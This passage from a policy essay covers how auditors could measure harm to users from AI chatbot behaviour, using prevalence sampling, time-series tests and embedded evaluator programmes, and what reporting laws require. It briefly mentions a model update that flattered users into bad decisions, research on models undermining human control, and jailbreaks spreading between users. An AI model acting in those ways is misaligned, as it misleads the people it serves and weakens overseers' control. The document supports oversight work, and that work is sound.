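Prevalence tracking is simpler still. The provider checks a random sample of users every week and reports the share who meet a fixed definition. OpenAI has done something like this once, but warned that later figures may not be comparable because its tools keep changing. To link the figures, a provider could run the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a few weeks and publish both results. The sample also has to be large. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a sample of 100,000 users contains about 70 cases, but chance alone could easily make that 54 or 86, so a real fall to 0.06% would be indistinguishable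 from chance variation.

A provider can test whether a fix worked with an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before the fix and compares it with what happened afterwards. In the invented incident, new cases rose by about 37 a week from week 3 to week 6. Extending that trend gives 373 cases in week 7 and 410 in week 8, or 783 in total. The actual total was 328, so withdrawing the update apparently prevented about 455 cases in two weeks. This estimate doesn't need a contact rate or a recovery rate, but it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else, such as the detector, changed in the same week. If the provider withdraws the update in stages, it can check whether the first assumption is reasonable by looking at cases among users who still have the update.

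With exposure logs and these three tools, an auditor can answer most of the questions a regulator would ask first: how many people the behaviour reached, how common the harm is now, whether the fix reduced it and how long people took to recover. The auditor needs a test for contagion, or a model that includes it, only to find out how many cases spread from user to user, or what would happen if the provider removed the source but didn't intervene in users' forums.

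### Data that no single company holds

Reddit or Discord may know who opened a post containing a jailbreak, but only the AI provider knows whether the jailbreak worked. An auditor would therefore need to match accounts across companies to follow a jailbreak from one user to the next, and many users would reasonably object to that. Comparing only the dates of popular posts with the provider's case counts would be less intrusive, but would not show who had read a post.

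Privacy also limits what researchers can do with a single company's logs. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user had been well the week before or recovered the week after. Their software summarises groups of conversations so researchers don't need to read individual chats. An audit would have to link each user's conversations over several months, which is much more intrusive. The provider could link the conversations on its own systems and give the auditor only weekly totals, such as how many users first affected in May were still affected each week in June. The auditor would then have to trust the provider's software or get permission to test it.

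In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set a precedent for part of this by letting three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage with the same privacy-preserving tool its own staff used. It also carried out an additional privacy audit of the data it shared. Such a programme would be well suited to studying exposure and prevalence, but recovery would be harder to study unless the tool could follow users over time.

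### What outside evaluators can see

Since September 2026, the largest AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. According to Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the six researchers have company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove a few categories of information, including customer data. Weekly totals might not count as customer data, but the details of individual cases probably would.

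METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that the company accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify. An audit of harm to users would involve fewer technical secrets, but the number of active users on each version could still be commercially sensitive.

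At OpenAI, the access is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine human control. That work could uncover a harmful tendency before release, but it would not show how many ChatGPT users a released model had misled.

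Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, in which its staff can use a handful of models and review selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from training and testing. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. An auditor who wanted exposure counts could also insist on publishing its requests and the company's responses, so that readers would at least know if the company had refused.

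In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* noted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. The first companies and evaluators to agree on a list of user-harm data could therefore have considerable influence on later audits.

### What the law asks for

Reporting laws mostly cover severe incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not how many users were exposed. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of catastrophic risks and deaths or injuries from events such as a loss of control, so an update that flattered millions of people into bad decisions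 would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but requires a similarly brief report.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm, including serious damage to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report relevant information about serious incidents, but the Act does not specify that this include how many users were exposed. Providers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models report the resulting harm and the victim or affected group, which is closer to an exposure count. For a faulty update, a provider could add the number of users who had received it, which should already be in its logs.
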